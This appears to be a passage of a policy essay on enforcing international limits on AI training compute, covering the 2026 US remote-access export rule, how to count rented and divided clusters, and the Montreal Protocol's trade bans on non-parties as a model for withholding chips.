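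American companies operate perhaps three quarters of the world's AI compute. If they won a similar exemption, ownership tests would apply mostly to the rest. Drafters who rely on home states need the United States to accept the rule for its own companies before they can expect it to bind other countries' companies.

### Duties that follow a company abroad

Home states can also forbid their own people and companies to help with a cluster, which doesn't require proving who owns it. The MIRI draft takes this approach to research. According to MIRI's account, the draft's duties "travel with people and organizations", and parties must make it unlawful for their people to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere in the world.

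These duties have no ownership threshold. A developer that paid for a banned project through six shell companies would break the law by making the payment, even if it owned no shares in the company at the end of the chain. A lender like Apex would also be covered if it came from a country that is party to the agreement and knowingly financed banned work.

The draft is weaker on training, where its rule applies only within a party's "jurisdiction", a term it doesn't define. A drafter could extend the "anywhere" wording to training runs. For a plain compute cap, the verbs "fund", "host", "supervise" and "equip" would be enough. Banning teaching and publishing would cause a dispute over free speech, and neither ban is needed to limit chips.

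Prosecutors must prove that money or staff went to a forbidden project, which is difficult in practice. MIRI's draft provides for researcher interviews, auditors inside selected organisations, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. It also offers former AI developers paid posts in safer research, which would make it more expensive for non-parties to hire them. MIRI warns that even a few frontier researchers moving to non-parties would give projects there a disproportionate advantage. Someone who leaves for good and never travels to a party risks little, and a company founded in a non-party has no such duties unless its staff or backers come from a party.

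President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, though the tax was not law when he made the threat. It would also put the burden on the parent company, but it would make building abroad more expensive instead of banning it. Gulf News quotes him as saying first that the United States would not allow such building, and then, "If they do that, they can." He also alluded to other, unspecified penalties.

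The tax is a poor template for enforcing a cap because it would apply to building in friendly countries as well as in havens, though a treaty could limit it to non-parties. Companies could also choose to pay it. Even a 100% tax would add only about $12 million to the cost of a cluster that could finish a run at the MIRI draft's limit in thirty days, and a developer expecting billions from a model that its competitors aren't allowed to build would gladly pay that. The tax also wouldn't apply to a company that builds nothing abroad and rents from a local owner.

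## Counting rented, shared and divided clusters

The 100,000 rented chips counted toward State A's total only when chips were counted by use, because they were in a country outside the agreement and a local company owned and ran them. Renting is also quicker to start and stop than building, and the customer's name doesn't appear on shipping or ownership records.

Dividing a cluster can keep each piece below the reporting threshold. Suppose the parties require a report on any site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that needs 5,000 can rent 900 at each of six small sites, none of which has to report. A threshold for each customer has the same weakness if providers check only account names, because five subsidiaries of the developer can each rent 1,000 in one building. The developer may still be able to use the pieces for one large training run, since developers can spread a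 run over several sites.

Most sharing is innocent, because cloud providers routinely divide their data centres among many customers. A drafter has to decide which pieces of computing capacity to add together, and who holds the information needed to do so. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing to a working example.

### How renting stayed outside US export law

In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, it did not consider software exported when a foreign customer ran it on an American server but could not download it.

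That advice mattered little until the United States began to restrict AI chips. The parent test of 2023 covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The text didn't settle whether a data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese company had bought them "for" that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold the computing power to China.

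In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider in any country was a red flag if the provider would train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But the warning concerned possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so an ordinary commercial rental could still go ahead.

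By 2026 renting had become a larger channel than smuggling, at least on one forecast. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* repeats a report that this was one of the main reasons for the rule.

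### What a supplier must now work out

A server maker with an order from a cloud provider in Norway needs a licence if it knows its servers will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The same duty applies to orders from almost anywhere outside the United States, and to anyone who later re-exports the servers or transfers them within a country. No licence exception is available, and BIS decides applications case by case.

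The server maker first has to check the provider's customers. The restricted companies are those the parent test already covered, from Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The customer checks also cover indirect ownership, because BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as National Law Review reports. Tracing owners through shell companies is as hard here as elsewhere, but the data centre has to do it if it wants the chips.

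The compute may also be "for" a restricted company that never logs in. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the duty covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Read literally, this could bring a data centre under the rule if an Indonesian start-up rented 1,000 H100s there and supplied a model to a Chinese firm. The server maker would have to know who rents from the data centre, and something about the renter's business.

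BIS adds up the computing power that all the restricted companies can use at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which are separate sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as one. The link can be purely digital. If the Norwegian provider runs two sites as one pool and rents 400 H100s at each to Chinese companies, the total is 800 and the maker needs a licence. If the sites were not linked, they would be counted separately and each would stay below the limit.

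"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data centre stays silent, that counts against the maker unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping. A maker that ships without a licence must tell the provider that a later change to restricted use would need one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the duty still holds when a manufacturer builds the American chips into a foreign-made machine, however small their share.

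Data centres that already rented a significant volume of compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define "significant volume", though anything above 12,000,000 TPP probably qualifies.

The added licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is separate from the renting rule and applies to the chips whatever their use. BIS will weigh how effective each country's own export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). American-owned recipients are exempt from this requirement but not from the renting rule, as WilmerHale points out. An American cloud company could therefore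 bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese customer.

The exception for recommender systems covers only systems whose sole purpose is to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. It excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A cluster that served a shopping site by day and trained a chatbot at night would not qualify. To rely on the exception, the provider has to know what its customer runs, not just who the customer is.

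The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. A Chinese company that rents chips there is therefore not covered, as National Law Review notes. The Commerce Department had proposed separate customer checks for American cloud providers, but these were still a draft when *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) surveyed US policy. A treaty that counts compute by use must close this gap in its parties' own territory, because a developer that had reached its limit at home could otherwise rent from another party.

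### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

Up to 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, stay under the limit. Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed to exceed it. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s are enough, or five of the large racks that hold 72 each. The limit is less than half of what the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. It is also far below the 10 MW at which BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to check more carefully, since a 10 MW site holds about 6,700 H100s.

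For a strict run cap, it is still too high. At the MIRI draft's rate of about 10^15 operations a second for each H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 758 of them takes

10^24 ÷ (758 × 0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.33 million seconds, or about 15 days.

| Size of run | Time on 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's limit) | 15 days | 32 |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (about the size of DeepSeek-R1) | 62 days | 130 |
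| 10^25 FLOP | 5 months | 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 3,200 |

So a developer could stay within the US limit and do twenty-four prohibited runs a year. The same limit would work well under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because few developers would wait four years for a model. BIS chose its number to keep restricted companies away from large volumes of advanced chips, and it accepts that they will use smaller amounts. Drafters who copied the number into a treaty would be accepting those smaller amounts too. They should instead calculate the chip limit from the run they want to forbid and the longest time a developer might plausibly spend on it.

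A limit on capacity also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. The rule treats someone who rents 700 H100s for a weekend the same as someone who rents them for a year, though the second customer can do more than a hundred times as much computation.

### Whether renting is an export

There were reasons besides BIS's own earlier advice to doubt that it could regulate renting. In August 2026, before the rule appeared, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie told The Information it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department can't enforce a regulation on remote access, Tom's Hardware reported. Congress had also seemed to think a new law was needed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but the bill has not become law.

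The government answers that it regulates chips, and that the phrase "for an entity" has covered renting since 2023. In the passage Holland & Knight quotes, BIS maintains that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to restricted companies themselves. According to BIS, it also covers chips exported on their behalf, for example when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. BIS advised companies that had broken the older control under this reading to report themselves.

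The half-share test and the new limit catch different cases. If a restricted company uses 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre, it has 60% of the compute but less than 12,000,000 TPP, so only the half-share test applies. If it uses 4,000 of 10,000, it has 40% of the compute but more than 12,000,000 TPP, so only the new limit applies. Nvidia already required its cloud partners to limit their Chinese business to 49% of services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A partner with 10,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times what the new limit allows. A percentage is a poor way to cap compute because the amount it allows grows with the size of the data centre.

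Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a ban that had been there all along without anyone noticing. The case for the rule looks strongest for chips not yet shipped, since export law has long made sales depend on how the buyer will use the goods. It is weaker for chips already abroad. BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer that needs its permission. But a data centre that has rented to a Chinese company since 2024 and continues to do so hasn't changed its end-use, so it is hard to see what it has transferred. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. This legal uncertainty matters little to the threatened penalty, a loss of future chips, because BIS can refuse the next shipment.

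A treaty can avoid most of this argument by explicitly covering compute services. Each party would make it an offence for anyone on its territory to provide compute above the limit without approval, and for its own companies to provide or buy such compute anywhere. The parties would need the American method, with its conditions on hardware, only for foreign providers in countries outside the treaty, which they can't regulate directly.

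### The first reactions

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the day after the rule's release, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Investors expected the rule to have a real effect. The Business Times reported that shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% that day, while the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9% on hopes of more demand for Chinese chips.

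Malaysia, the host with perhaps the most to lose, chose to go along. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply and planned to inform all 117 approved projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also wanted Washington to clarify what the rule meant for services to third parties. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case where operations stopped for six months and a quarter of current construction was postponed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

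Malaysian officials could not say how much of the business the rule would affect. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. The second finance minister said that the largest operators were mostly Western and used their capacity themselves. Both could be roughly true, but the government had no records to check either claim, because Malaysian law did not require data centres to name their users. The trade ministry acknowledged that it had no details yet on customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

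In the same article, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says the records were missing because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Operators of colocation sites, which supply the building and power while tenants bring the machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the compute. If a host that intends to comply lacks these records, the parties should not expect a haven to have better ones.

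Some operators may also rearrange their networks. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would treat them as linked, and whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but any definition of a linked site will influence how companies connect their sites. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. The number of data centres that apply for licences by mid-February will be better evidence than anything said in the first weeks.

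### What the MIRI draft treats as one cluster

The MIRI draft is much stricter about which chips belong together. Its term is "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, or about 253,000 TPP. The US limit is 47 times as high. Chips form one set under the draft if any of these is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between the separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total.
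- They are networked to perform a workload together.

The location test counts chips regardless of who owns them. If ten unrelated tenants of a colocation building each have one server with eight H100s, the building holds 80 and is a covered cluster. The US rule would cover a shared building only if restricted companies used more than 758 of its chips. The tests differ because MIRI wants inspectors wherever anyone could do a forbidden run, while BIS wants to know how much compute a particular group of companies can access.

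An engineer can apply the bandwidth test by inspecting the equipment, without knowing what the customer is doing. But a bandwidth figure fixed in a treaty will become outdated, and companies can design around a published number. The joint-workload test guards against both problems because it applies however slow the connection is. It corresponds most closely to BIS's "linked data centers", but it is the hardest to check, because an inspector has to learn what the machines were doing as well as how they were connected.

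Training depends on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Memory limits how large a model the chips can hold, and two clusters with the same TPP can have very different amounts of it. A drafter who sets the threshold in TPP should check how much memory that allows, and may want to add a memory limit so that a cluster counts if it exceeds either one.

None of the three tests adds together chips that one customer rents at unconnected sites. A company could rent 16 H100s from each of fifty providers for fifty unrelated jobs, and no covered cluster would exist. That may be fine under a run cap, since none of the jobs could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than about two years, but a stock cap would miss all 800 chips.

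### Adding up by site, by customer or by workload

The following cases all involve 3,000 H100s in non-parties. The last column treats every customer as a restricted company under the US rule. The other columns show the largest total that each counting method would give.

| Arrangement | By site | By customer | By workload | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, one job, one building | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | over the limit |
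| One company, one job, five linked buildings with 600 each | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 | over the limit |
| One company, five separate jobs, 600 chips from each of five unconnected providers | 600 | 3,000 | 600 | under the limit |
| Ten unrelated companies with 300 each in one building | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | over the limit |

Counting by site is easiest for the provider, which has to report its address, chips and network links but not its customers. Chip sellers can confirm much of this from their invoices. But for a drafter who cares about large users, the method gets the last two rows wrong, because it misses the company with five providers and flags the ten small tenants.

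Counting by customer catches a tenant that divides its cluster, but only if the provider traces each account to its ultimate parent. Otherwise five subsidiaries count as five customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions that the US rule already raises for providers, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is reselling it. In a colocation building, the landlord can't answer these questions, so the company that rents out the machines should have to check its customers, and the landlord should have to name its tenants.

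No provider can see what its customer rents from competitors, however. This explains the "under" in the third row, where the US rule adds up customers within one linked group of sites but not one customer's rentals across unconnected providers. To fill that gap, a treaty would need a central register to which every provider reported each customer above some minimum size. If the minimum were 100 H100-equivalents, a company could reach the US limit without being reported by using eight providers. If it were 16, the company would need 48, and each additional contract would be another chance for someone to ask questions. The lower minimum would also bring in many ordinary businesses, whose competitors would want to see the register, so the parties would have to keep it confidential.

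Counting by workload fits a run cap best, because the cap limits the size of individual workloads. It also requires the most from providers, who would have to distinguish one customer's training job from another's inference. If a job were split among several providers, each would see only its own part. A treaty would do better to count by workload as a second step, after a customer's total compute has passed a set threshold.

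That total can be the chip-hours that providers already record for billing. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours on the MIRI draft's assumptions, whether the customer uses 2,000 chips for six days or 100 chips for 117 days. Providers could report every customer that approached that figure over a year, and the register could add up the hours across providers and subsidiaries. The trigger would also catch innocent customers. A bank that ran 400 H100s around the clock to answer customers' questions would pass it in 29 days. The provider would then have to check what the bank was running, and its technical records would usually be enough to show that nobody was training a large model.

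## Withholding chips from countries outside the agreement

None of these ways of counting covers a developer that was founded in a country outside the agreement and has its own cluster there, but the parties can still refuse to sell it chips.

The obvious model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its negotiators faced a simple form of the haven problem, because limiting CFCs in some countries could move production to others. Article 4 therefore restricts trade with countries outside the treaty.

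### What Article 4 restricts

*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol required parties to ban CFC imports from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1 January 1993, according to the current text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The import ban meant that factories outside the treaty lost customers in member countries, and the export ban meant that countries outside it lost supplies from members. As the parties added other chemicals to the treaty, they added matching bans.

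The export ban at first applied only to developing-country parties, according to the 1987 text, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Industrial countries could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100,000 tonnes and sold 30,000 to a non-party would then have counted as consuming 100,000 tonnes instead of 70,000. The parties agreed on a complete export ban in the 1990 London amendment.

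Paragraph 3 extends the import ban to products that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the parties adopted a list of these products, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans. The European Community gave its customs officers the matching tariff codes. Without this paragraph, a non-party could have exported its CFCs inside refrigerators.

Paragraph 4 covers products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties had until 1994 to decide whether a ban on these was feasible. They found it "not feasible" for the time being, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing the matter. Customs officers can't detect the solvent the way they can detect the gas in a refrigerator, because it is gone from the circuit board before the board reaches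 the border.

Under paragraphs 5 to 7, parties must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and may not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recovering, recycling or destroying the chemicals is exempt.

Under paragraph 8, the parties can let a non-party keep trading if they find it in full compliance and it has submitted its data. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia, the first country to benefit, from 1 January 1993 until its own membership took effect. Under *Decision IV/17C*, other non-parties that notified the secretariat of their compliance and sent figures by 31 March 1993 could trade provisionally until the next meeting.

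Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the protocol but has not accepted the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance. This is why the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists Belgium, Poland and Portugal beside Tajikistan, Kenya and Haiti in its exemptions. They were all late in ratifying the 1999 Beijing amendment. A compute treaty would need the same rule, because its thresholds will have to change and some parties will want to keep the old ones.

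The newest trade clause is in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, the limits on HFCs needed 20 ratifications and took effect in 2019. The bans on trade with non-parties need 70 ratifications and start on 1 January 2033, which gave parties over sixteen years' notice. Such long notice is harmless for HFCs, which gradually leak from refrigerators and must keep being replaced, but it would encourage stockpiling of chips.

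### Whether the clause brought countries in

When the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. More than 160 states have ratified the Kigali Amendment, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were among those that joined in 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*.

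The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade clause much of the credit, in a 1997 paper and in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. Suppose that staying outside saves a country $12 million a year, and that each party that refuses to trade with it costs it $200,000. With 29 parties, the country loses $5.8 million in trade and stays out. At 60 parties, the tipping point, it breaks even, and at 150 it loses $30 million and joins. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries, so the treaty can end with almost no members or almost every country. Barrett therefore also emphasizes a second clause, which kept the protocol from taking effect until at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified, so that it started close to the tipping point.

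The threat also has to be believable, because refusing trade hurts the party that refuses. Barrett argues that parties also gain from refusing, since it stops production from moving to the outsider. This gain grows as more countries join.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, describes the trade clause in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* as in effect the protocol's only enforcement mechanism. Duncan Brack's 1996 study *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* gives South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, as an example of a country that the clause persuaded to join. South Korea joined in 1992.

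The statistical evidence is thinner. In a 2003 paper, Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg found little sign that a country's decision to ratify depended on its trading partners' decisions. In a 2016 paper on the timing of ratification, Ulrich Wagner did find that countries joined sooner as others joined. Barrett's account predicts that pattern, but so does the simpler idea that governments copy one another. Neither study can isolate the clause's effect, because every country outside the treaty faced the same bans on the same dates, which leaves no comparison group.

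There are also good rival explanations. Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper and arrived sooner than industry had predicted. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring over $1.3 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses these figures to explain why the United States backed the treaty. Aid mattered for the large developing countries. In 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

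The Basel Convention of 1989 shows how a trade clause can fail. It bars trade in hazardous waste with non-parties but lets parties trade with them under separate agreements, so the United States, which has never ratified it, has little need to. Those agreements have to meet much weaker conditions than the Montreal exemption set, which required a non-party to match the treaty's own limits. Bans on trade with non-parties are still popular with drafters. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, written for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, recommends that negotiators consider banning all imports of covered plastics from non-parties to deal with free riders.

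The Montreal Protocol's trade clause probably persuaded countries like South Korea to join, since they had exports to lose and no strong reason to keep using CFCs. It is much less likely to have been enough for China or India. A compute cap would start with fewer advantages than the Protocol did, because nobody has a cheap substitute for a large training run and governments disagree about whether the danger is real.

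### Breaches by parties

The worst known breaches of the Montreal Protocol came from countries that had joined it. In the mid-1990s CFCs became one of the most valuable smuggled goods in Miami, by some accounts second only to cocaine. American production was ending and taxes had raised the price, while factories in Russia and in developing-country parties could still make CFCs cheaply. The parties responded in 1997 by requiring licenses for every import and export, and later discussed a study of whether to track shipments between parties, according to a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

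The larger case came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, which is used to blow foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. China had been a party to the treaty for over twenty years. Emissions fell sharply after the discovery and stronger Chinese enforcement. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting*, the episode led the treaty's bodies to identify a range of institutional weaknesses.

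Scientists detected the rise in CFC-11 emissions because the gas mixes into the air, where they were already measuring it. Even so, they published the finding about six years after the rise began. Chips leave no such trace in the air, so a compute treaty would have to rely on tracking them from the factory.

### The argument over trade law

A ban on trade with some countries but not others appears to conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members may not ban imports or exports and must treat one another equally. GATT makes an exception for measures that protect life and health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant non-parties is the best defence against a charge of arbitrary discrimination, because the ban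 then depends on whether a country complies, not on whether it has signed. No WTO member has ever brought a case against Article 4 of the protocol.

Governments that withhold chips would more likely rely on the exception for national security. The United States holds that each government judges its own security interests, but a WTO panel decided in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that panels may review such claims. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. Parties to a compute treaty could promise not to sue one another, but that promise would not bind WTO members outside the treaty. An exemption like the one in the Montreal Protocol would therefore be useful legal protection as well as a fair offer.

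### Chips in place of CFCs

Each part of Article 4 has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Article 4 | Ozone | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled substance | CFCs and later chemicals | AI chips |
| Products containing it | refrigerators, air conditioners | servers and racks |
| Products made with it | circuit boards cleaned with CFCs | trained models |
| Technology for making it | chemical plants | lithography machines, memory production |
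| Exempt technology | recycling equipment | monitoring equipment |

US law already has the first two categories. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes one heading for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more at high density, and another for computers that contain any such chip. The notes to the MIRI draft, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, say that inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. Products made with chips are the hard category, as products made with ozone-depleting chemicals were under the Montreal Protocol. Whether to restrict models is a separate decision.

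Article VI of the MIRI draft is a stricter version of the export ban. The treaty's technical body would monitor the production of memory and processors, through testing, packaging and assembly, and track each chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Production would halt at any plant that could not be monitored. Chip sales between parties would be approved by default, and no party could sell chips to a non-party.

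Chipmaking equipment faces stricter rules, even between parties. Scher and colleagues would require the governing council to assess whether the buyer might divert the machines or withdraw from the agreement, and then to approve each transfer by consensus. They worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, so each could veto the other's purchases. China would find this harder to accept because it depends on foreign equipment.

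The draft would be improved by adding the Montreal text's exemption for compliant non-parties, which matters most for Taiwan. Taiwan cannot join UN treaties, but it kept to the ozone limits without being a party. TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors according to the draft's notes, does most of its manufacturing there. A treaty led by the United States and China that banned trade with every non-party could therefore cut off the main source of advanced chips. The WTO avoids this problem by admitting separate customs territories. A compute treaty could do the same, or it could exempt Taiwan if Taiwan accepted full monitoring.

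If the parties to a stock cap couldn't agree on a complete export ban, they could count chips sold to non-parties against the selling country's cap. An American sale of 30,000 H100-equivalents to a non-party would then use up 30,000 of the American allowance. Such sales would still be allowed, but the seller's government would have its own reason to refuse them.

### How strong the lever is

Withholding supply should work better for chips than it did for CFCs. Many countries could make CFCs themselves using 1930s chemistry, and the Montreal Protocol mainly threatened their exports. Few countries could make an advanced AI chip. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

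Making a chip requires every link in this chain, so if every supplier of one link has joined, an outsider cannot build the same chip. It may still be able to build a worse one with older machines, as Chinese manufacturers do. The treaty should therefore take effect only once the states that control at least one essential link have ratified it, just as the Montreal Protocol took effect only once states accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified.

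There is some evidence that refusing a country chips changes what its companies do. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for chip sales to several Middle Eastern countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how the Emirati company G42, after months of negotiation, sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner in exchange for Nvidia chips. This is one company in a friendly country, and it gave up suppliers rather than a business in uncapped training, but the case suggests that a host that wants many chips will make real concessions to get them.

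A country that makes no chips would have a clear reason to join a stock cap, since any allowance above zero is better than an embargo. The embargo in the MIRI draft weakens that reason by letting companies in non-parties rent chips in party countries, where monitors can check that nobody uses them for forbidden training. A bank in a non-party could get its computing without its government joining. A ban on renting, which the notes mention as a possible further step, would put more pressure on non-parties but also give them a reason to buy their own chips wherever they could find them. For a run cap, monitored rental looks like the better choice, because it removes the ordinary demand that could provide cover for a forbidden cluster.

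### Chips already abroad

An embargo doesn't remove the chips that a haven already has. Those chips may last longer than the few years that *If Anyone Builds It* gives as the working life of an AI chip. Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and a haven that couldn't buy newer ones would keep the old ones running until they broke.

If a haven has 100,000 H100s when sales stop and loses a fifth of its remaining chips each year, it will have about 33,000 after five years. That decline is useful for a stock cap, but a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days needs only about 130 chips. The haven would take about thirty years to fall below that number, or thirteen if it lost two-fifths of its chips each year.

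Better methods would more than make up for the lost chips if the haven's developers kept up with the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues estimate. The stock would shrink by a fifth each year, but each remaining chip would become three times as useful, so the haven's total capacity would multiply by 2.4 each year. After five years, the remaining third of the chips could do what would take about eighty times the original stock with today's methods. The MIRI draft bans the relevant research for this reason, but the ban doesn't bind researchers in countries outside the agreement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar objection to American controls, which did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building a strong model cheaply. However, DeepSeek-R1 still took about four times as much compute as the MIRI draft allows, which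 weakens the example.

The stock could also grow before the ban starts. Negotiations over a cap would be public for months or years, and developers and likely havens would buy chips early. The treaty should count or freeze sales from a date before its text is known. A party that withdrew would be harder to deal with, because it would keep chips it had bought lawfully under the presumption of approval.

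The long-term remedy is a chip that its maker or the treaty body can check or disable remotely. Drawing on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, Scher and colleagues think that mechanisms that can withstand a state's covert attempts to break them would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting these mechanisms to existing chips might take another one or two years if the parties were already tracking those chips. A haven would not hand over its old chips for refitting, so the mechanisms would cover only chips sold to it after they were developed.

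### Small shipments

Under a run cap at 10^24 FLOP, the first 130 smuggled chips do most of the harm. They cost about $4 million at the 2025 price and fit in 17 ordinary eight-chip servers, which no customs service could promise to stop. Chatham House describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread and growing, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged grey markets. By contrast, smuggled CFCs, which the ozone treaty restricts, do harm in proportion to their quantity, so a ban that stops 90% of the trade prevents about 90% of the harm. The same is roughly true of chips under a stock cap.

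The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised locations. If chips were diverted to a haven, this would mainly help to catch the reseller after the chips had left. An embargo can make it very hard to assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips in a country outside the agreement, which helps under a high run cap or a stock cap. Under a low run cap, the parties need other measures too.

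### If a supplier stays outside

Whether withholding chips works depends on which suppliers join the treaty. A small supplier outside it would do little harm to a stock cap, but could defeat a low run cap by filling a single order of a few hundred chips.

China is the only likely alternative supplier at the moment. When the Biden administration was designing its chip rules, American companies warned that Chinese suppliers would "backfill" any orders they had to refuse. Officials replied that China could not export large numbers of AI chips. As of January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for use at home. The officials' defenders accepted that the American advantage would shrink as Chinese factories improved. An embargo would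 make it shrink faster by sending orders from countries outside the agreement to China.

The United States has tried to extend its control to Chinese chips too. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning may deter a bank that does business in New York, but it is unlikely to deter a haven's government. China would take it as an insult and would not stop exporting because of it.

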